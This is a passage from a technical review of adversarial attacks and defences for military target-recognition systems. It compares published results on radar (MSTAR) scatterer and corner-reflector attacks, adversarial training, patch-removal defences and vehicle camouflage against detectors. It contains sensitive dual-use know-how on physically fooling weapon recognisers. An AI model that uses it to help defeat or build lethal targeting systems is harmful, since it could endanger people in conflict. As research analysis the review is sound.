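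Lipschitz networks need only one pass to provide a guarantee, and that guarantee doesn't depend on chance. Their designers constrain every layer so that the output can never change by more than the input does. If the score of the leading class exceeds every other score by more than √2 · ε, no change to the input within a Euclidean distance ε can change the classification. Prach and Lampert consider this the most practical route to guarantees at present, but they report that robust networks still perform far worse than one might hope, even on simple datasets with small values of ε.

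Patches need a different kind of proof, which assumes a limit on the area of the change but not on its strength. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) broke two earlier, uncertified defences and proposed the first certified one. That defence calculates upper and lower bounds on every value inside the network that hold whatever the patch contains. Later methods mostly rely on voting or masking.

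*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) uses voting to certify a classification against any square patch up to a set size. Its base classifier labels one small region of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out, and each label counts as one vote. For an image 100 pixels wide, vertical strips 10 pixels wide, one starting at every column and wrapping around at the edge, give 100 votes. A patch 10 pixels wide can touch at most 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 strips. At worst, it switches all 19 votes from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by 38, so a lead of more than 38 votes is safe. An image with 72 votes for "truck" and 28 for "tank" is therefore certified, but one with a 65 to 35 split is not. Using small square blocks instead of strips raises the count to 10,000 votes per image, an amount of computation that *Efficient Certified Defenses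 Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) criticises.

A masking defence blanks out one area of the image after another, choosing the areas so that at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it lies. Under that mask, the attacked and clean images are identical. If the model recognises the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, a procedure that compares its answers under different masks is certain to recover the right one.

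Both methods assume that part of an object is enough to identify it, which is plausible for a large vehicle in a sharp photograph but doubtful for one that is 15 pixels long. Both also assume an upper limit on the patch's size in the image. Painting a whole vehicle or covering it with netting exceeds that limit, and so does a patch that grows too large in the image as the munition approaches.

The proofs also do not cover other physical changes. A new viewing angle alters most pixels. Moving a metal reflector changes the radar echoes before the system forms an image, and the result may not resemble faint noise or a square patch. A certificate for camera images does not cover the infrared or radar channel. In Wu and colleagues' tests, randomized smoothing was right less than 20% of the time against even fairly weak versions of the patterned spectacle frames, and slightly more than 60% of the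 time against strong sticker attacks on 40 images of stop signs. These results do not contradict the theorem, because the attacks lay outside the radius it covers.

A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. A recogniser trained to recognise ten types of military vehicle has to classify an image of a bus as one of the ten, and it may do so by a wide margin. The proof then confirms that no small change to the image will alter that wrong classification.

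## Laboratory tests on radar images

Tramèr and Boneh proved, for an invented problem, that protection against faint, widespread changes can rule out protection against a few strong ones. Radar offers a practical test of that conflict, because someone with access to the data can change every pixel faintly, while an enemy in the field can fix pieces of metal to a vehicle to add a few bright spots to its image. Researchers have tested defences against both kinds of change, nearly always on the same public dataset.

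### MSTAR as a stand-in

The MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dataset comes from a 1990s programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. An airborne radar with a resolution of about 30 centimetres imaged ten types of ground vehicle from every side. Eight are combat vehicles: the T62 and T72 tanks, the BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60 and BTR70 armoured vehicles, the 2S1 self-propelled gun and the ZSU234 anti-aircraft gun. The other two are the ZIL131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. Each image measures 128 by 128 pixels and shows one vehicle near the centre. In the standard test, a network trains on 2,747 images taken with the radar pointing 17° below the horizontal, then classifies 2,425 images taken at 15°.

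These tests are easier than they sound because a single vehicle represents each type and appears in both the training and test images. The network only has to recognise it again from an angle two degrees lower. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAIPAS* that all images of a type show the same physical scene, so the ground around the vehicle can also reveal its type. Networks seem to use this information. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) made heat maps of the pixels that most influenced a network's answer, which highlighted the background more than the vehicle. A weapon would have to recognise targets on ground that its training images never showed.

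MSTAR tests also count any wrong label as a success for the attacker. This includes labelling a T72 tank as a T62, even though a weapon looking for armoured vehicles would strike it under either label. The dataset contains no cars, buses or empty fields. Only the images of the D7 bulldozer give any idea of how often an attack makes a harmless vehicle look like a target, and researchers rarely report those results separately.

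### Added scatterers against pixel changes

The test in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* is the most useful of these because it compares three ways of training one network, attacking each version both with faint pixel changes and with added scatterers.

The scatterer attack SMGAA represents each added scatterer with seven numbers that set its brightness, position, length, orientation and type of shape. A standard model of radar reflection turns the numbers into an echo, and the usual processing turns the echo into a bright spot with blurred edges, like a real one. SMGAA adds this spot to the image of the vehicle. Because radar image formation is linear, this gives the same result as adding the echo to the original signal. The attack then follows the gradient, as PGD does, but adjusts the seven numbers instead of the pixels.

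They first attacked eight ordinary networks, using 1,000 test images that all eight had classified correctly. A single scatterer fooled the networks 53.7% of the time on average, and three fooled them 87.2%. The attack was less effective without access to the target network. Three scatterers designed against one network fooled a different one in about a quarter of cases.

The defence test used three versions of AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images. The first had ordinary training, and the second had adversarial training with PGD, with a budget of ε = 4/255. The third used the same min-max objective as the second, but with three scatterers as the inner attack. To save time, the attack took 20 steps from one starting point in training, but up to 90 steps from each of 100 starting points in testing. The table gives the percentage of images that each version classified correctly.

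| Attack | Ordinary training | PGD training | Scatterer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 96.5 | 97.4 |
| PGD | 41.9 | 86.5 | 13.4 |
| 1 scatterer | 39.6 | 39.3 | 80.8 |
| 2 scatterers | 17.6 | 19.3 | 62.5 |
| 3 scatterers | 8.1 | 10.9 | 46.3 |

PGD training more than doubled accuracy under PGD but did almost nothing against scatterers. Scatterer training raised accuracy under three scatterers from 8.1% to 46.3%, and also helped against one or two scatterers, which the training had not included. But it left the network far more vulnerable to PGD than it had been with no defence. Each kind of training lowered clean accuracy by less than two points, so a developer who tested only clean images and the attack used in training would have missed the weakness to the other attack.

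A confidence threshold would not have caught most of these errors either. When three scatterers fooled the scatterer-trained network, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 80.7%, compared with 91.0% for the ordinary network.

### Why each defence misses the other attack

PGD may alter each of the 7,744 pixels that AConvNet works on (the central 88 by 88) by up to 4/255, about 1.6% of full brightness. Three scatterers concentrate 99% of their energy in about 96 pixels, just over 1% of the image, and can change those pixels by much more. Measured by Euclidean distance, PGD can change the image by at most 88 × 4/255 = 1.38, while three scatterers changed it by 3.58 on average. The scatterers' changes therefore lie well outside the set that PGD training covers.

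Scatterer training has the opposite gap. Three scatterers have 21 adjustable parameters in total, and every combination produces a few smooth spots. PGD can change thousands of pixels independently, so it can create fine-grained patterns that no arrangement of three scatterers could produce. A network trained only on spots has not been trained to ignore such patterns.

Filtering tests support this account. The researchers smoothed the attacked images with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. This removes fine patterns but leaves most of a broad bright spot in place. Across the eight ordinary networks, filtering cut PGD's success rate from 53.8% to 7.6%, while the success rate of three scatterers fell only from 87.2% to 62.7%. PGD had a smaller budget in this test, to match the average change that the scatterers made.

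This explains why scatterer training failed to protect against PGD, but not why it made the network weaker. The toy problem behind Tramèr and Boneh's proof suggests that a network that can no longer rely on individual bright spots may depend more on faint texture across the whole image, which is what PGD alters. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they measured the effect on only one network.

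The attack's success rate in the field could be higher or lower than 46.3%. SMGAA designed new scatterers for every image, as if the enemy knew the radar's exact viewing angle. It also placed some of them in the vehicle's radar shadow. Lemeire and colleagues object that a real object there would reflect nothing, because no signal reaches it. But the attack could not make a scatterer brighter than the brightest point on the vehicle. When the researchers relaxed this limit slightly in a smaller test on 100 images, the success rate of a single scatterer against the ordinary networks rose from 45.6% to 79.3%. The software scales each image to its brightest point, so one very bright spot dims everything else. Nobody tested this version of the attack on the defended network.

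### Training against both attacks

An obvious remedy is to train on both attacks at once. *FACTUAL* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) did this with PGD and the On-Target Scatterer Attack (OTSA), which places scatterers only on the vehicle, avoiding the radar shadow. OTSA is about as damaging as SMGAA. In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024), three OTSA scatterers reduced the accuracy of three ordinary networks from 97–98% to 8–17%.

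FACTUAL uses contrastive training. For every image, the researchers made two altered copies, one with PGD and one with OTSA. The first stage trains the network to produce similar internal descriptions for images of the same type of vehicle, attacked or not, and different descriptions for images of different types. A simple classifier then learns to predict the vehicle type from these descriptions, and a final round of training adjusts the whole network.

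The resulting network classified 99.7% of clean images correctly, 94.4% of a mixture of PGD and OTSA images, and 89.6% of PGD images alone. An ordinary network of the same design scored 44.5% on the mixture. The best earlier result that Wang and colleagues cite for PGD is 80.9%, but it came from a smaller network whose first training stage did not use labels, so their method may not account for all of the improvement.

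If the mixture contained equal numbers of each attack, the network must have been right on about 99% of the OTSA images, almost as if they had not been attacked. That is surprisingly high, given that scatterer training reached only 46.3% in the SMGAA tests. Weaker attacks may explain the difference. OTSA ran for only ten steps, and the fixed training set of 81,000 images suggests that the researchers computed the attacks once instead of recomputing them as the network changed. They also do not state which network the test attacks targeted. If it was the ordinary one, the 94.4% measures resistance to attacks transferred from that network, not to an attacker who knows the defended one.

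The result is still encouraging, because it doesn't suggest that training on scatterers has to destroy protection against PGD. But the test used the same two attacks as the training, and an enemy might use a different one.

### Fitting a robust network into a small computer

Adversarial training often needs larger networks, but a munition has limited space and power for computing. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested whether a network can stay robust when it is made smaller. They trained three networks with PGD, then removed weights one group at a time, starting with the groups whose removal would save the most hardware resources relative to their importance to the network's output. After another short round of adversarial training, they stored most of the remaining weights as 8-bit integers. They ran the resulting networks on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose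 circuits can be configured for a specific task.

The table gives their results on MSTAR, before and after compression. The attack was PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255, twice the budget in the SMGAA tests.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Size in megabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% → 97.5% | 75.7% → 73.8% | 1.96 → 0.54 |
| AlexNet | 92.3% → 92.4% | 75.4% → 73.1% | 228 → 12.5 |
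| Two-Stream | 94.8% → 94.1% | 83.8% → 82.5% | 1.01 → 0.18 |

Compression lowered robust accuracy by between one and a little over two points. These losses may be partly due to chance. When the researchers compressed Attn-CNN for speed on two different chips, one version reached 77.6% under PGD and the other 70.8%, compared with 75.7% for the original. The compressed AlexNet classified an image in about a fifth of a millisecond, so limited onboard computing power is unlikely to keep adversarially trained classifiers of this size out of a weapon.

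The results on their second dataset, FUSAR-Ship, give reason for caution about those on MSTAR. FUSAR-Ship contains radar images of ships, and the researchers used five classes with only 500 training images in total. The three networks classified just 45–55% of clean images correctly before compression, and 39–42% under PGD. An army with few images of an enemy's vehicles might be closer to this case than to MSTAR.

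Wickramasinghe and colleagues measured robustness only against PGD attacks. Since PGD training gave AConvNet almost no protection against scatterers, their figures are little evidence of how robust their models would be against an enemy who attaches metal to a vehicle.

### Voting over synthetic views

*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) changes the classifier's input instead of retraining the classifier. The method adapts randomized smoothing by varying the viewpoint instead of adding noise. A generative model takes the radar image and the angle from which the radar recorded it, builds an internal three-dimensional description of the object, and produces images of it from other angles. The classifier labels each synthetic view, and the most common label becomes the final result. The generative model is meant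 to reproduce the vehicle but not the attacker's changes, which do not behave like parts of a solid object.

The researchers tested the method on 500 MSTAR images, 50 of each type. The table gives the percentage that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Attack | No defence | 1 synthetic view | Vote of 10 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 44.0 | 82.9 | 95.5 |
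| PGD, ε = 0.005 | 0.0 | 82.4 | 94.2 |
| OTSA, 1 scatterer | 59.2 | 82.5 | 90.9 |
| OTSA, 3 scatterers | 30.5 | 75.3 | 85.6 |
| SMGAA, 1 scatterer | 53.9 | 81.5 | 91.6 |

Under the strongest PGD setting, accuracy rose from 0% to 94.2%. That setting still allows only small changes to the image, less than a third the size of those in the SMGAA tests and less than a sixth of those in ARMOR. The gains against scatterers are more interesting, because this defence was not trained on scatterers and PGD training had failed against them. Ordinary randomized smoothing did badly in comparison, because noise weak enough to leave the vehicle recognisable did not stop PGD, and stronger noise reduced accuracy on clean images to 29% or less.

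The exact figures call for caution because the undefended classifier correctly classified 90.0% of clean images but 99.5% after the researchers added a little random noise. Noise should not improve accuracy that much, so the two results may come from different test conditions.

The larger problem is that Brignac and colleagues computed every attack against the classifier alone, as if the attacker did not know that a generative model stood in front of it. An informed attacker would treat the generative model and the classifier as one system and look for changes that survive the redrawing. This would take more computation, because each step would have to account for several random views. But the defence also consists of neural networks, so it may have the same kind of weaknesses.

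An attacker who knows about the defence might not need to fool the classifier, because all ten views come from the same altered image. If the alteration makes the generative model draw a different vehicle, the classifier can label every view accurately and the vote will still be wrong. The votes are then no more independent than those of an ensemble whose members share a weakness. Brignac and colleagues leave both the robustness of the generative model and informed attacks to future work. Until someone tests such an attack, the 94.2% applies only to attacks by an enemy who does not know about the defence.

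The method also depends on a generative model trained on images of these vehicles from all sides. MSTAR supplies such images for its ten vehicle types. A developer might have only a few images of a new enemy vehicle, and the model could then redraw it as a type with more training images.

### Flagging suspicious images

A recogniser could also refuse to answer when an image looks suspicious. Ye and colleagues built one from Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight is a range of likely values instead of a single number. The software classifies the same image several times, drawing new weights each time, and measures how far the runs disagree:

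U = H(average of p₁, …, p_T) − average of H(p₁), …, H(p_T)

Here pᵢ is the list of class probabilities from run i, T is the number of runs, and H is entropy, which is zero when all the probability falls on one class and grows as the probability spreads out. If half the runs give "tank" a probability of 1 and the other half give "truck" a probability of 1, the average is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit. Each run has an entropy of zero, so U is 1 bit. If every run gives an even split, both terms are 1 bit and U is zero. U is therefore high when the runs disagree, but not when they all find the image ambiguous. An attacked image should lie further from the training data, where the possible networks are less likely to agree.

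Ye and colleagues tested three networks on 500 clean images and 500 OTSA images for each number of scatterers from one to three. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of clean images, the networks detected 66–86% of attacked images. When the threshold wrongly flagged 20%, they detected 81–92%. The software also marked the pixels that most influenced the answer. When it marked 50 pixels, it located 55–91% of the scatterers, depending on the network and the number of scatterers.

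When attacks are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose an enemy has altered 10 of 1,000 vehicles, and the software flags 80% of the altered vehicles and 10% of the rest. It then flags 8 altered vehicles and 99 ordinary ones.

Ye and colleagues designed the warning for a person who can look again. An autonomous weapon would need a fixed rule instead, and the sensible one is not to strike when the warning appears. This would protect a bulldozer that scatterers have made to look like a tank, but it would not help against an enemy who wants to hide a tank, because the weapon would not strike a tank that was either flagged or mislabelled. The method is therefore better suited to preventing false targets than missed ones, but the tests did not measure these errors separately. They also did not include an attack designed to fool the classifier while keeping U low, which an enemy who knew about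 the warning would attempt.

### Two newer attacks

Zhang and colleagues' attack, SRAW, exploits the networks' reliance on the background. It warps the image slightly rather than adding spots or changing pixel values one by one, and it lets the background stretch more than the vehicle. Against eight undefended networks trained on MSTAR, it succeeded on 78.6% of the images they had classified correctly.

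They then tested three defences on one of the networks, a ResNet: PGD training, randomized smoothing and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | No defence | PGD training | Randomized smoothing | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.1 | 48.3 | 77.0 | 46.2 |
| SRAW | 81.7 | 63.0 | 79.7 | 78.6 |

PGD training gave some protection against bending, more than AConvNet gained against scatterers, but the bending attack still worked nearly two times in three. JPEG compression stopped many PGD attacks but hardly any SRAW attacks, much as the median filter removed fine patterns but left scatterers in place. Zhang and colleagues do not describe adapting either attack to the defences, so an attacker who knew about them might do better.

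SRAW would be hard to use in the field, as Zhang and colleagues accept, because bending a radar image means moving the apparent position of the ground as well as the vehicle. They suggest deceptive jamming, in which a transmitter sends the radar false echoes. The training data may be a more immediate concern for a weapon's designer, because a network that recognises a tank partly by the field it stands in will fail on a different field even when nobody is attacking it.

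SAIPAS is closer to something an army could build. Lemeire and colleagues simulate corner reflectors, which are sets of three metal plates that meet at right angles and send a radar signal back the way it came. Earlier scatterer attacks assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle. SAIPAS tests each candidate arrangement of reflectors on images of the vehicle from many angles, looking for one that works from all directions.

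Four reflectors fooled AConvNet in 69.1% of cases. When the researchers placed them at random, still with one facing each quarter of the compass, the rate was only 7.4%. Most of the effect therefore came from where the reflectors stood and how they pointed, rather than from the added bright metal itself. When the viewing angle was known exactly, a single reflector fooled the network up to 99.2% of the time. The gap between 99.2% and 69.1% gives some idea of how much assuming a known angle raises the success rates in other scatterer tests.

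Lemeire and colleagues tested SAIPAS only on undefended networks, so its effect on defended ones is unknown. Scatterer training, FACTUAL and semantic smoothing are natural candidates for such a test. They might do better against SAIPAS than they did against SMGAA or OTSA, because a single arrangement that must work from every side is a weaker attack than one designed for each image.

### From altered images to real reflectors

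In an October 2026 revision of their paper, Lemeire and colleagues report that nobody has yet physically demonstrated an attack on SAR recognition. Their own simulation uses a model that closely matches measurements of real corner reflectors, but it leaves out signals that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle's hull, as well as cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. The attack also assumes that the vehicle stays still, that crews can place every reflector precisely, and that the enemy knows the radar's specifications. Reflectors placed at some of the computed positions might cover a hatch or an optical sight.

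In 2018 Goodwin and colleagues altered the simulated radar signal before the software formed an image from it, and trained a network on the results. On average, the smallest change that fooled the network grew from 2.01% to 2.13% of the image's magnitude, a gain about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Still, the method limits training to changes that could arrive through the antenna, unlike PGD applied to the pixels of the finished image.

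PGD is a digital attack, so a high score against it matters mainly if an enemy can get into the weapon's data. Tests with scatterers are a better guide to how a defence would perform against an enemy in the field. If a defence fails against simulated scatterers, it has a weakness that its developer should take seriously. Success against them is much weaker evidence that the defence works, because it may have learned to recognise the simulator's simplified spots, and real reflectors on armour could look different.

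An outdoor experiment could settle part of this at moderate cost, since corner reflectors are cheap and radar engineers already use them. It would need flights from several directions over the same vehicle with no reflectors, with reflectors at random positions and with reflectors at computed positions. It would also need civilian vehicles. The recogniser would have to search the whole scene, whereas every test described here began with an image already centred on a vehicle. Corner reflectors are among the brightest objects in a radar scene, so reflectors that make a classifier mislabel a tank could also make the tank easier for the first stage of the weapon's software to find.

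## Laboratory tests on camera images

Unlike the MSTAR tests, much of the recent camera research is on detectors, which have to find the vehicle in a scene before classifying it. This research therefore covers more of the steps a weapon takes to recognize a target, although the scenes mostly contain pedestrians and family cars.

### Why detectors are harder to defend than classifiers

A classifier gives one answer per image, but a detector scores thousands of candidate boxes. YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018, scores 10,647 of them in an image of 416 by 416 pixels. An attacker can create a false target by raising just one box's score above the confidence threshold, so a defence must protect all of them. Hiding a vehicle is harder, because the attacker must lower the score of every box that fits it. A single pattern can still do so, since neighbouring boxes rely mostly on the same pixels.

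A vehicle may also fill half the frame or only a few dozen pixels, and the camera may view it from the side or from above. Detectors trained on everyday photographs handle some of these views badly even without an attack, including the steep views that a munition mostly gets as it dives on a vehicle. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* reports simulations in which YOLOv3's average precision on an ordinary car was 99.8% with the camera 20° above the horizontal, but 45.3% at 60°. (A box counts as correct here if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover.) Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, left out views from more than 45° because accuracy was so low there. In their views from the top, the detector classified the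 car as a mobile phone.

Patches are a further difficulty because they far exceed any small perturbation budget. A budget of ε = 8/255 lets an attacker shift each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range, but inside a patch the attacker can turn black into white, a change about 32 times as large.

### Where adversarial training of classifiers stands

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. If someone finds a stronger attack on an entry, the ranking uses the lower accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who run the leaderboard, also publish results with their software for two harder datasets: CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of larger ones.

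| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leader | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Leader | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.5% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 64.0% | 35.0% |
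| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leader | 78.6% | 59.7% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by almost 30 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues' network. The network with the highest robust accuracy as of April 2026 dates from 2024 and is nearly as accurate as ordinary networks on clean images. But faint changes still make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise recognise.

The leading model was trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many images as in the CIFAR-10 training set. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the model's developers, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, measured how robustness grows with network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. They predict that robustness will level off at about 90% and call large further gains from scale impractical. In a small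 test, they estimated that people also level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) attributes the heavy computing demands of adversarial training to the attacks that the software computes during training.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a formula to many public models in which the success rate of attacks falls by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's parameters. The attacks were random changes, masks and image corruptions, and none of them searched for the worst input, so the formula describes ordinary failures better than failures caused by a deliberate attack. A munition's computer also has little room for a model ten times as large.

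Training a network to resist faint changes can also make it less robust to weather. Croce and colleagues ran four CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network recognised 74.4% of them, and three adversarially trained networks recognised 22.0% to 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption, so fog may be an exception. But fog is common on battlefields, so a developer would have to test for it separately.

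### Adversarial training of detectors

There is much less evidence on detectors. Liu and colleagues designed a camouflage for a car and tested it on rendered images against Faster R-CNN, a common detector. The camouflage succeeded 89.8% of the time against the ordinary detector and 75.6% after adversarial training. Four other defences helped less. Limiting unusually strong signals inside the network lowered the success rate to 81.4%, smoothing the image lowered it to 85.2%, and reducing the image's fine detail in other ways lowered it to 87.0%. Training with blanked-out squares made no difference.

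Liu and colleagues do not describe the adversarial training, but the 2014 paper they cite for it used faint changes spread over the whole image. Their detector had probably never trained on a camouflaged car, so the 75.6% figure may be a poor guide to what suitable training could achieve.

The paper also reports no mean average precision (mAP, average precision averaged over all classes) for the defended detector on clean images, so readers can't tell how much performance on those images was lost for the 14-point gain. The two ResNet-50 classifiers in the table above give a rough idea of the possible loss, since adversarial training lowered that design's clean accuracy by 12.5 points. A detector could lose more because it has to locate objects as well as name them, but with enough data the loss might be small, as it was for the CIFAR-10 leader.

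### Finding and removing patches

Other defences leave the detector unchanged but look for a patch in each image and blank it out or smooth it over before passing the image on. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine patch defences, along with two certified ones, under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, which they inserted into photographs of people to produce 94,000 images. The attacker knew the detector but, in the main test, did not know the defence.

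The table gives average precision for detecting people in the presence of patches designed to hide them. The "worst" column gives the lowest result across all combinations of detector and attack.

| Defence | What it looks for | Mean | Worst | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7% | | |
| NutNet | Areas unlike clean images, using a generative model | 76.5% | 55.8% | 0.07 |
| PAD | Areas that do not fit the scene | 76.1% | 41.0% | 32 |
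| NAPGuard | Patches like those in its training set | 75.9% | 46.9% | 0.46 |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% | 0.83 |
| Ad-YOLO | Patches like those in its training set | 63.1% | 26.6% | 0.06 |
| SAC | Patches like those in its training set | 60.9% | 20.6% | 0.04 |
| Jedi | Areas of high disorder | 58.9% | 19.0% | 3.4 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong signals inside the network | 56.7% | 6.4% | 0.42 |
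| DIFFender | Areas unlike clean images, using a generative model | 56.2% | 12.0% | 12 |

The three best defences more than doubled average precision. PAD is far too slow for a weapon, because a munition flying at 50 metres per second would cover 1.6 kilometres while PAD cleaned one image. NutNet could process about 14 images per second on the researchers' hardware, but its benefit varied by detector. The score for YOLOv7, the detector that resisted the patches best without a defence, fell from 65.1% to 63.7% with NutNet.

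The accuracy with which a defence located patches was a poor measure of how well it protected the detectors. NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, gave better protection. PAD tended to mark large areas of background as part of the patch, which did little harm in the digital tests. But when Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone from 3 to 9 metres away, PAD did worse than many of the other defences because it mistook people for patches and removed them from the image. In a weapon, the same mistake could hide a target or a civilian next to it.

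Patches that look like natural pictures, such as a photo of a dog, are harder to remove, and most defences improved average precision against them by less than ten points. But these patches also do less damage. The undefended detectors still scored 71–73% against two natural-looking types, compared with only 34–44% against three other types.

Three of the defences learn from examples of patches, and Zheng and colleagues retrained them on their larger collection. Average precision rose by a mean of 15.1 points, with a rise of 9.6 points for the five types of patch in the new training set and 28.7 points for two types of clothing pattern left out of it. The gains varied widely. Against one of the clothing patterns, SAC improved from 4.2% to 71.3%, but Ad-YOLO only from 18.3% to 22.4%. Ad-YOLO is the closest of the nine to adversarial training, since its developers alternate between making new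 patches and training the detector on them. Its small gain fits the theory that such training protects mainly against the changes it includes.

Like the certified patch defences, removal works only if part of the object stays visible. Blanking out a pattern that covers a whole vehicle would hide the vehicle, which is what the enemy wanted.

### Patches designed to beat the defence

Zheng and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence, and concluded that adaptive attacks "can substantially bypass existing defenses". SAC failed easily, and an attacker can get past LGS by making the patch smoother. NutNet had won the main test but was more vulnerable here than DIFFender, which had come last. Zmask and Jedi held up relatively well because they detect properties that a patch needs to work, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch.

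PAD was hardly affected. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its large segmentation model, which makes useful gradients difficult to compute. They say DIFFender resisted attack because of its randomness. RobustBench excludes defences with random outputs or without usable gradients because, as Croce and colleagues explain, such defences often make only gradient-based attacks harder and do not become much more robust. An enemy who searches for patches in another way might therefore defeat both PAD and DIFFender.

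In a test against a single patch, NutNet scored about 87% and the two certified defences scored about 70%. But the certified defences' proofs also hold against adaptive attacks, provided the patches stay within the assumed limits. NutNet is the most practical of the top three for a weapon because it is fast, but its score in the main test applies only while the enemy does not know the weapon uses it.

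### Weighting sensors by the weather

Chen and Chu, in *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection* (2023), propose a defence that needs neither retraining nor patch removal. An aircraft observes the same area with a camera, an infrared sensor and SAR, and each sensor's software estimates the probability that a target is present. Their Adaptive Defense Pipeline combines these estimates:

P = α · P(camera) + β · P(infrared) + γ · P(SAR)

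The weights α, β and γ add up to 1 and depend on the weather. Rain and cloud reduce the weights of the camera and the infrared sensor, and higher temperatures increase the infrared sensor's weight. If P reaches a threshold, a human operator examines the images and decides. Otherwise, the search of that area ends.

Chen and Chu tested the idea with ten runs in a commercial war-game simulator. They represented the attack by drawing each sensor's probability of success at random from a low range and adjusting it for the weather. They did not run a detector or design an actual attack. In one run, at 21°C with moderate rain and cloud, the three sensors scored 41%, 39% and 55%. The weights were 0.256, 0.363 and 0.381, so the combined score was 45.6%, just over the 45% threshold.

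The combined score passed the threshold in nine of the ten runs, compared with five for the camera, six for infrared and eight for SAR. This advantage depends on the threshold. The second row of the table shows the results for the same published scores with a threshold of 50%.

| Threshold | Camera | Infrared | SAR | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

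A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest scores it combines. In these runs its mean was 48.1%, below the 50.9% for SAR alone. Averaging makes the score vary less from run to run, which helps when the threshold is slightly below the mean and hurts when it is slightly above.

The weights also do not change when a sensor is attacked. On a clear day at 20°C, they would be 0.31 for the camera, 0.39 for infrared and 0.31 for SAR. If an enemy reduced the camera's score to zero and the other two sensors both scored 60%, the combined score would be about 42%, and the search would end without anyone looking at the images. The runs did not measure false alarms, and Chen and Chu rely on the operator to catch them. An autonomous weapon has no operator at that point, so only the threshold could screen them out.

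### Camouflage over a whole vehicle

Defences have concentrated on patches, but recent attacks cover the whole object. The designer renders a three-dimensional model of the object from many directions and adjusts its surface pattern until the detector stops finding it. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* deals with two problems in this process. A distant car covers so few pixels that each image can be used to adjust only scattered points of the pattern, and a change that improves the pattern from one direction may worsen it from another. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, address lighting. Their software separates the colour of the paint from the light falling on it, so they can design the pattern for many lighting conditions and concentrate on those in which it works worst.

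*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, starts from patterns that soldiers might wear. It fixes a palette of camouflage colours and adjusts only the layout of the coloured patches. Its targets are computer-rendered people in patterned clothes, not vehicles.

The table compares the main results. The figures are average precision, except those for PAV-Camou, Liu and colleagues' camouflage. Its figures are precision in the rendered test and the share of video frames in which the detector found the car in the scale-model test. The Voronoi figures are a stricter form of average precision, and the starting figures for that test are for similar patterns with a random layout.

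| Camouflage | Test | Detector | Without → with camouflage | Defended detector tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient calibration | Rendered car | YOLOv3 | 90.2% → 2.2% | No |
| Gradient calibration, re-tested by Lou and colleagues | 1:24 scale model | YOLOv3 | 91.3% → 56.2% | No |
| R-PGA | Rendered car | YOLOv3 | 52.5% → 2.3% | No |
| R-PGA | 1:24 scale model | YOLOv3 | 91.3% → 28.4% | No |
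| PAV-Camou | Rendered car | Faster R-CNN | 87.4% → 9.1% | Yes |
| PAV-Camou | 1:20 scale model | Faster R-CNN | 81.8% → 9.1% | No |
| Voronoi | Rendered people | YOLOv10 | 59–70% → 26–29% | No |

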